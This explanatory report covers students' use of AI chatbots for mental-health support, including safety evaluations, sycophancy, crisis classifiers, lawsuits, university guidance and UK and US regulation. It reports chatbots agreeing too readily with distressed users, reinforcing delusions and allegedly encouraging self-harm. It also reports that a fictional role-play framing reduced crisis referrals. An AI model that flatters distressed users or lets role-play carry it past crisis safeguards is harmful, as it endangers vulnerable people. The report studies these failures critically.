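An AI judge's ratings are reliable only to the extent that they agree with clinicians' ratings, and clinicians don't always agree with each other. In the study by Vowels and colleagues, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 89.4% of the time, but only 65.7% of the time when rating how severe a suicide risk was. The AI judge matched the clinicians' final consensus on 94.2% of items. Liao and colleagues asked six experts whether the definitions of harmful behaviour were sound, but they don't report comparing the AI judge's labels with clinicians' labels for the same conversations. Their percentages are therefore more useful for comparing chatbots than for measuring exact rates of harm.

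Invented users may also behave differently from students. A real student might write "cant do this anymore" and then nothing for an hour. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that AI-simulated patients with depression wrote longer messages and used more varied language than real people. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated patients wrote much like real users of an AI therapist, but the real conversations came from studies that had excluded people at risk, so the comparison could not show whether the simulated crises were realistic.

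Tests of older models are now mostly of historical interest. Benson and colleagues cite earlier research in which both general-purpose and therapy chatbots often expressed stigma and responded badly to messages about suicide and delusions. The leading models of 2026 do much better. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, endorsed delusions at a rate of 36.7%, compared with 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. However, whether students benefit from this progress depends on which model they use. Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, met only 20.2% of the *DistressBench* criteria for recognising a crisis, compared with a median of 82.5%.

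### Why chatbots agree too readily

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy, probably comes partly from training on people's ratings. Developers train a second model to predict which of two replies raters will prefer. This model gives each reply a score, and developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

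This training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 55% of the time. In the standard formula, its advantage in score is the natural logarithm of the odds:

score advantage = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Developers usually add a penalty that stops the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If training worked perfectly, it would multiply the odds of the agreeable reply by *e* raised to the power of the score advantage divided by the penalty's strength. With a score advantage of 0.2 and a penalty strength of 0.1, that is *e*², or about 7.4. A chatbot that had agreed half the time would then agree 88% of the time. Training can therefore amplify a small bias, although the real numbers vary between companies and raters sometimes prefer an honest objection.

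A chatbot can harm a distressed student by agreeing with them, even when nothing in the conversation sounds alarming. For example, a student might write that their flatmates obviously hate them and that they plan to stop eating in the kitchen. An agreeable chatbot might praise the student for setting boundaries instead of asking, as a friend might, what the flatmates had actually said.

Anthropic used an AI classifier to measure how often Claude is sycophantic in conversations about personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against what Claude had written. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships,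 where they also gave only their own side of the story. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when it faces pushback and a one-sided account.

Anthropic then tried to reduce this sycophancy through training. It created artificial conversations in which users pushed back in typical ways, had Claude write two replies to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade the replies against the company's written principles. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as the previous version. Anthropic changed other things between the two versions, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

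In longer conversations, a chatbot's agreement with the user has more time to build up. In a study by Rein and colleagues, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, trying to expose its faults. They reported that the chatbot was sycophantic during a crisis in 15 of the conversations and reinforced delusions in 10. The results show that these problems can occur when testers keep pressing one model, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

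### Where crisis safeguards can fail

The separate software that scans conversations for danger is usually a classifier, which estimates the chance that the user is at risk. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system follows fixed rules. Besides showing a helpline number, it might send the conversation to a more cautious model, block the reply or alert someone. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more students who are joking, writing an essay on suicide or saying that an exam nearly killed them.

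The classifier can miss a message that is indirect or depends on something the user wrote an hour earlier. A fictional setting can also bypass a safeguard. When Benson and colleagues told models to play a fictional character before the user disclosed a symptom, referrals fell substantially. They chose popular characters from Character.AI, so the role-play resembled what many young people do for fun.

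A filter can also respond to the wrong signal. In tests by Rein and colleagues, a filter caused Claude Fable 5 to return a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with an increasingly agitated user, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, where the danger was more obvious. Excluding the blank replies raised the model's score from 69.4% to 75.3%. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and the consumer app may not have it.

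Whether ChatGPT alerts other people depends on the user's age and settings. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents can receive safety notifications about a teenager's use of ChatGPT. Most university students are adults, so these notifications do little for them. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact who could be notified if the user might need support. Students who use ChatGPT to avoid worrying other people may not choose one.

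### Lawsuits and case reports

The best-known lawsuit involving a student is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old Californian filed in August 2025 after his suicide. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the messages could be accurate, since chatbots in tests have recommended a helpline and still behaved harmfully in the same conversation.

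OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the parents sued. It refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. A Californian court has since brought a number of mental health cases against the company into one proceeding. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement on them because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is a fair point about any lawsuit, though OpenAI, as the defendant, has an interest in making it.

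After the families' lawsuits, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The claim about agreeableness resembles the research on sycophancy, but a bias that arises from people's ratings doesn't by itself show that a company intended it.

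OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system could be perfect. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter limits and parental controls. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reports that the company promised to keep improving its protections for children.

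AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) explains that the states are suing under consumer protection laws. Such cases usually depend on whether a company treated customers unfairly or misled them, for example by presenting a product as safer than it was. A state could therefore win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and a settlement might leave the claims unproven. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that the attorneys general want strong safeguards. A court could order these, or OpenAI could agree to them, without a finding about what happened to any one user.

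Allegations can come to look like findings when people repeat them. Liao and colleagues write that the BBC "documented" the case of a 14-year-old Florida boy whom a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged to kill himself, but the headline of the BBC article they cite attributes that claim to mothers. The researchers are more careful about a man whose death led to a lawsuit against Google, writing that the suit "alleged" that Gemini drove him to suicide.

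Clinical reports can add medical detail that a complaint lacks. Psychiatrists have described patients who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, sometimes after drug use, days of poor sleep or an earlier mental illness. A doctor can examine the patient, read the messages with permission and see whether the delusions fade with treatment. But sleeplessness can be an early sign of mania or a result of talking to a chatbot all night, so even a careful report may not show whether the mania or the heavy chatbot use came first.

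A single transcript can prove that a chatbot wrote something dangerous, but proving that the chatbot caused a death requires knowing what the person would have done without it. To work out how common such harm is, researchers would have to count all the users who came to harm and compare them with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. Lawsuits can't provide that count because families sue only if they find the messages, suspect the chatbot and can face a court case. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, since they have no reason to sue.

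Many users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The worldwide rate is about nine deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, and many would have left distressed messages. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that number by 1%, about 810 more or fewer people would die each year, but individual cases would look much the same either way.

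## What universities, health services and regulators have done

Universities have mostly responded to students' use of chatbots by publishing advice. Medical device regulators have more power, but their rules depend on what a chatbot's maker intends it to do, so they mostly do not cover ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Several American states have passed their own laws.

### Guidance from Bath and Edinburgh

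The University of Bath accepts that students will use AI and tries to steer them towards low-risk uses. It suggests asking a chatbot to list worries before a meeting with an academic adviser, put feelings into simple words, organise a crowded week or recommend ways to relax. The university says students can use the answers to think through their options, but shouldn't let a chatbot make important decisions. It advises them to check anything a chatbot tells them about medication, diagnosis, self-harm, eating or abuse with a professional.

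Bath tells its students not to rely on AI in a crisis, use it to decide whether they need urgent help, or treat it as a therapist or doctor. The university says anyone thinking about harming themselves should contact a person instead, and it lists phone and text services. It does not monitor students' private use of AI, so it cannot step in when a chatbot gives unsafe advice. It also warns that chatbots may give unsafe information even to students who follow the guidance.

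Some of this guidance is hard for students to follow. Bath asks them not to share sensitive information, but a student can't get help describing their feelings without sharing some. The rule about self-harm may be hardest to follow for the students it applies to, such as the young woman who used ChatGPT when suicidal because she didn't want to worry anyone. An anonymous helpline might suit her better than talking to someone she knows.

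The University of Edinburgh published similar guidance in June 2026. It gives more space to possible benefits, such as avoiding waiting times, cost and stigma, or tracking moods to discuss with a professional. It also includes a checklist for judging a chatbot, based on principles from the charity Mental Health UK. The university advises students to find out whether people with mental health conditions helped to develop the chatbot, whether clinicians tested it, and how long the company keeps users' data. It admits that the answers may be hard to find, and that they are more likely to be favourable for a purpose-built chatbot.

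Edinburgh also advises its support staff to consider why a student prefers AI, explain the risks kindly and suggest human support to use alongside it. It advises against suggesting that the student stop using AI immediately. This seems sensible, because a student who expects disapproval may stop mentioning the chatbot. Most of the Belgian students who had been in therapy had never told their therapist that they used one.

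The Edinburgh guidance claims that generative AI cannot effectively detect suicide risk, which is too sweeping for the leading models of 2026. In tests, these models usually recognise an explicit crisis, even when they handle it imperfectly. The guidance also tells students that the more information they add to a request, the better. Extra detail may improve the reply, but this advice conflicts with the page's own warning about privacy. Neither university cites evidence that its guidance changes what students do.

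### What university mental health advisers report

*The AI guidance gap is a mental health problem* (Spacey, 2026) describes a survey about the 2024/25 academic year of UMHAN members, who advise and mentor students with mental health conditions. When describing how AI affected their students, members most often mentioned students using it like a counsellor or therapist, for reassurance or help with anxiety.

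The advisers who answered the survey were unsure how to respond. One had heard of students using AI as a therapist and of one who used it as a form of self-harm, and said "we are not really ahead of this". Another reported occasional worrying stories of AI offering options for suicide. These accounts are partly second-hand, and Spacey does not say how many members mentioned each use. Only 128 of about 800 members answered, and they work with students who are already struggling, so the survey can't show how common any of this is among all students.

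Of the respondents, 57% said their university had an AI policy or guidance for students, 4% said one was in progress, 4% said it had none and 29% didn't know. The question covered AI in general, and a university may have rules about essays but no advice on emotional support, so the share of respondents whose university has guidance on mental health use is probably lower.

University AI rules can also cause distress. In the same survey, 38% of members had supported students whose universities had penalised them for using AI. Some disabled students had stopped using software provided for their disability because they feared it might count as generative AI.

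### Safe-use advice, approved chatbots or more human support

The main argument for teaching safe use is that students already use chatbots and will continue whatever their university decides. Advice costs little, and it can cover ChatGPT, which most students already have, as well as products a university might buy. The main objection is that this approach relies on distressed people to judge the replies they receive. A student who has learned that chatbots agree too readily may still not notice it when they are upset late at night and a chatbot agrees that their flatmates hate them.

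A university that provides its own chatbot can choose one with tested safeguards, negotiate how the company handles data, and connect the chatbot to its staff. The trial evidence is also better for purpose-built chatbots than for ChatGPT, although the benefits are modest. Dartmouth College, for example, planned to spend 100,000 hours shaping a student wellbeing chatbot called Evergreen, according to *AI should support student services, not impersonate them* (Times Higher Education, 2026), by the Australian academics Michael Cowling and Joseph Crawford.

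Cowling and Crawford would restrict such chatbots to tasks like explaining services, booking appointments and helping students prepare to talk to a person. They would rule out counselling, diagnosis and assessing people in a crisis, and they want the chatbot to refer students to human help at the first mention of distress. These limits would reduce the risk, but they would also exclude much of what Kai did in the largest student trial, so a university that adopted them could not expect the same effect on anxiety.

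The main objection to an approved chatbot is that the university becomes responsible for its failures, while most students might keep using ChatGPT instead. Fewer than half of the Swiss students offered Safespace accepted, and students elsewhere feared that staff might read what they typed into a university chatbot.

Kieran Phelan of the University of Nottingham makes the case for human support in HEPI's *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026). He argues that students look for help online when university support is hard to reach, and that recorded lectures, anonymous mass teaching and the loss of places to meet have made friendships harder to form. The Canadian texting trial provides some experimental evidence for his position, since daily messages with another student reduced loneliness more than messages with a chatbot. The trial also suggests that some human support can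 be cheap.

Offering counselling to every student who uses AI for mental health support would be expensive. If 14% of Bath's students, about 3,100 people, use AI this way and each had 5.6 counselling sessions instead (the American average), they would need about 17,400 sessions a year. A counsellor who saw 20 students a week for 40 weeks could provide 800 sessions, so the university would need about 22 more full-time counsellors. The real need would be smaller, because many of these students want help with a bad week rather than counselling. But extra daytime appointments would do little for students who want a reply at night or don't want to talk to a person.

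Advice on using AI safely costs so little that a university can offer it alongside either approved chatbots or human services. Those two draw on the same funds, and no trial has compared how much students benefit from spending the money on one or the other.

### What happens to what a student types

A student's messages go to the AI company's servers, and the company normally stores the conversation in the student's account. The University of Edinburgh warns that companies may use these chats to train their models or for other purposes, depending on their privacy policies. Some large companies train on chats from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. Companies usually don't train on chats from accounts that a university pays for, but the university may be able to obtain those chats, for example during an investigation.

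Models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, although training doesn't store each message as a record. Deleting a chat after it has been used for training doesn't undo that training. The company may keep a deleted chat for some weeks, or longer if the law requires it. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. Company staff or contractors may also read some conversations, such as those that safety software has flagged.

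Bath advises students to leave out their name, student number, address and the names of other people. This makes a leaked conversation less damaging, but the student still isn't anonymous to the AI company, which usually has an email address or phone number for the account. A friend may also recognise the student from a course, a small town and the date of a break-up.

Conversations with a counsellor have confidentiality protections that conversations with ChatGPT lack. Counsellors can usually share what a client tells them only with consent, or in limited cases such as serious danger or a court order, and clients can complain to the counsellor's professional body about a breach. US federal courts also generally prevent anyone from using what a patient told a psychotherapist as evidence. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally doesn't apply to a chatbot that a company offers directly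 to the public.

British students have more rights over their data. UK data protection law applies to AI companies, treats health information as especially sensitive, and lets people ask for a copy of their data or, in many cases, its deletion. But it doesn't put those companies under the same duty of confidentiality as a counsellor.

### An experiment with privacy notices and warnings

*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* tested whether students trust a chatbot more sensibly if it tells them about privacy and its own limits. In March and April 2026, 768 college students in China read about an imaginary university chatbot that offered information, reassurance and coping suggestions.

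The researchers randomly assigned 192 students to each of four versions of the description. One had no notice. Another added a promise to collect little personal information, protect it and explain how it would be used. A third added a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy, crisis help or medical treatment, and that people in severe distress should contact a professional. The last version had both. Students then rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5, and these were the average scores:

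| Measure | No notice | Privacy promise | Warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that recognises the chatbot's limits | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Intention to use it appropriately | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Risk of relying on it too much | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help if needed | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

The warning raised students' intention to seek professional help by 0.5 points, an effect size of about 0.7, averaged over the versions with and without the privacy promise. It lowered the risk of over-reliance by about the same amount. The promise had little effect on either, but it made students more willing to use the chatbot. Together, the two notices raised trust by 0.64 points, more than the 0.36-point sum of their separate effects.

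These effects are probably much larger than they would be in real life. The warning told students to contact a professional if their distress was severe, and the questionnaire then asked whether they would, so they may have been repeating what they had just read. They were also reacting to a short description rather than using a chatbot while upset, and students may soon stop reading a notice they see every day.

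The privacy promise raised trust even though the chatbot didn't exist and had no data protection to inspect. A company could therefore make students more willing to confide in a chatbot by promising privacy, whether or not it kept the promise. The researchers recommend stating specifically what data the company stores, for how long, who can read it and how to delete it. A better test would show such statements to randomly chosen users of a real chatbot and count how many follow a link to the counselling service.

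### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) considers software likely to be a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does something more complex than storing information or displaying fixed content (*Digital Mental Health Technology* guidance, July 2026 version). An AI coach, companion or therapist automatically meets the complexity criterion, so its status depends on whether its purpose is medical.

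A product has a medical purpose if its maker intends it to help diagnose, monitor, treat or prevent a mental health condition, or symptoms serious enough to be clinically relevant. In the MHRA's examples, an app that addresses poor sleep only as an everyday wellbeing problem is not a medical device, but it has a medical purpose if its maker also says that better sleep can prevent depression.

Besides a product's label, the agency considers advertising and social media posts, and it can check how typical users understand the product and what they use it for. In one of its examples, a company calls its app a wellbeing product, but doctors regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. The company must either meet the medical device rules or make sure that people stop using the app for a medical purpose. A university clinic that recommended a "wellbeing" chatbot to depressed students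 might create the same obligation for its maker.

A product can have medical device status without being independently checked. The MHRA's *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification* (2026) explains that makers can certify the lowest-risk devices, class I, themselves. Higher classes need assessment by an approved outside body. A chatbot that offers therapy exercises but makes no diagnosis may fall into class I in Great Britain.

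The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction. It has a separate policy for low-risk wellness products that don't claim to diagnose or treat anything, and it chooses not to enforce its device rules for some other low-risk software. The device rules don't cover ChatGPT in either country because OpenAI doesn't market it as a treatment.

The FDA and the MHRA are still working on rules that suit generative AI. Their officials discussed this at an industry conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. In the UK, a national commission on AI in healthcare published 44 recommendations in September. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reports that the government accepted all of them, but this does not in itself change the law.

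On 23 November, the MHRA and NICE, which evaluates treatments for the NHS, opened a scheme in which developers and regulators will work out how to assess AI mental health products. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) acknowledges that device rules may apply to some of the chatbots people use for support but not to others. The agency has also sponsored a standard for trials of digital mental health products, due in early 2027, which will cover comparison groups and follow-up periods, both of which were weak in many of the student trials.

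### Advice from the NHS and professional bodies

In January 2026, the MHRA and NHS England published free resources for the public and for professionals, including teachers. Health Tech World's *MHRA issues digital health app guidance* (2026) lists five things to check before using a mental health app: what it claims to do, who it is for, what evidence supports it, how it handles personal data and whether it is a regulated medical device.

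Two professional bodies for counsellors passed this advice on. BACP's *New guidance on safe use of mental health apps* summarises the checks, and NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies* points out that an unregulated product isn't necessarily unsafe but may have had fewer checks. Both explain that people can report harm, and the MHRA collects these reports through its Yellow Card scheme.

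The checks suit apps whose developers make claims about mental health. They are much less useful for ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool whose developer makes no specific claim that a student could check against the evidence. The advice to report harm from regulated products also doesn't cover the chatbots most students use. If the regulator receives few reports about ChatGPT, that will be weak evidence that it rarely causes harm.

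### What Ash's users did after it left the UK

Strict rules for purpose-built chatbots could push people towards general-purpose ones. Some evidence comes from Ash, a free wellbeing chatbot that the American company Slingshot AI withdrew from the UK in January 2026, citing uncertainty about whether the UK had a route for wellbeing products outside the device rules. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, then asked former users where they had turned for support.

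| Source of support since Ash | Used at all | Relied on most |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | 40.4% | 27.1% |
| Friends, family or partner | 33.7% | 16.4% |
| No support sought | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| Other mental health or wellbeing apps | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| Private therapist or counsellor | 16.5% | 8.1% |
| NHS services | 14.9% | 4.9% |

Of the 157 people who used general-purpose AI, 78% chose it partly for instant access and 74% partly for low cost. Only 19% chose it because it seemed more helpful than the alternatives. In written comments, some people missed Ash's memory of earlier conversations or weekly reflections, while others found ChatGPT just as good. A few used software that hid their location to keep using Ash.

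The survey didn't record what people had used before, so it doesn't show how many switched because of the withdrawal. Many may already have been using ChatGPT alongside Ash. People who sought no support may have been left without help they needed, or may no longer have needed any. Among those who sought none, 57% said their wellbeing had been worse than usual in the past month, compared with 37% of the others. Losing Ash could have contributed to this, but low mood can also stop people from looking for help.

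The sample is also a poor guide to students. Slingshot invited 7,415 users at random, but only 393 (5.3%) responded. They had used Ash for a median of ten sessions, compared with two for those who did not respond. Only 12% of respondents who gave their age were 18 to 24. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot, which told the users it invited that the results would inform its policy work. People who wanted Ash back therefore had a reason to respond, and perhaps to stress what they had lost.

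Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their results are still evidence against assuming that people who lose a chatbot will go to a therapist or the NHS. Comparing British users with similar people in a country where Ash remained available would show how much of this behaviour the withdrawal caused.

### American state laws

American states have moved faster than Congress. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted 18 relevant laws in 16 states as of 25 October 2026. Moen works for an app maker but links each entry to the official text. Six of the laws deal specifically with AI therapy or mental health chatbots. These four show how much they differ:

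| State | Main rules | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations | Up to $10,000 |
| Nevada | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or doctor, or offer AI programmed specifically to provide professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 |
| Utah | Companies may offer mental health chatbots, but must disclose that they are AI and may not sell what users type | Up to $2,500 |
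| Tennessee | Companies may not advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy. The enacted laws restrict companies and clinicians, so students in Illinois can still ask ChatGPT about a panic attack.

The Illinois approach protects people from products that pose as therapists. But unless a professional conducts the therapy, it may also bar a chatbot such as Kai, which helped students in a trial. Utah's approach keeps such products available and deals directly with privacy, but it relies more on users to understand what a chatbot can't do. None of these laws has been in force long enough to show which approach leaves people better off.

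The other 12 laws cover companion chatbots in 11 states, including New York and California. They require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Whether the laws cover ChatGPT depends on how each state defines a companion. Students who choose ChatGPT already know it is AI, so the disclosure probably changes little for them. The referral rule addresses a real danger, but it doesn't make the rest of a conversation safe.

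States have recently focused on children. New York's latest law, signed on 28 October 2026, bans companion chatbots from using 12 kinds of unsafe feature with under-18s, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From 1 January 2027, the state attorney general can sue companies that break the law, and penalties can include shutting down a chatbot. Companies must also check users' ages and then delete the age data (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

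In September, California's governor signed legislation that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. The state's new measures also limit children's chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most university students are over 18, so the protections for children would not apply to them, although an audit might lead a company to make its chatbot safer for everyone.

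More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, though many bills never become law. There is no federal law on AI therapy, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. An American student's legal protection therefore depends largely on their state, and may change if they go home to another state for the summer.
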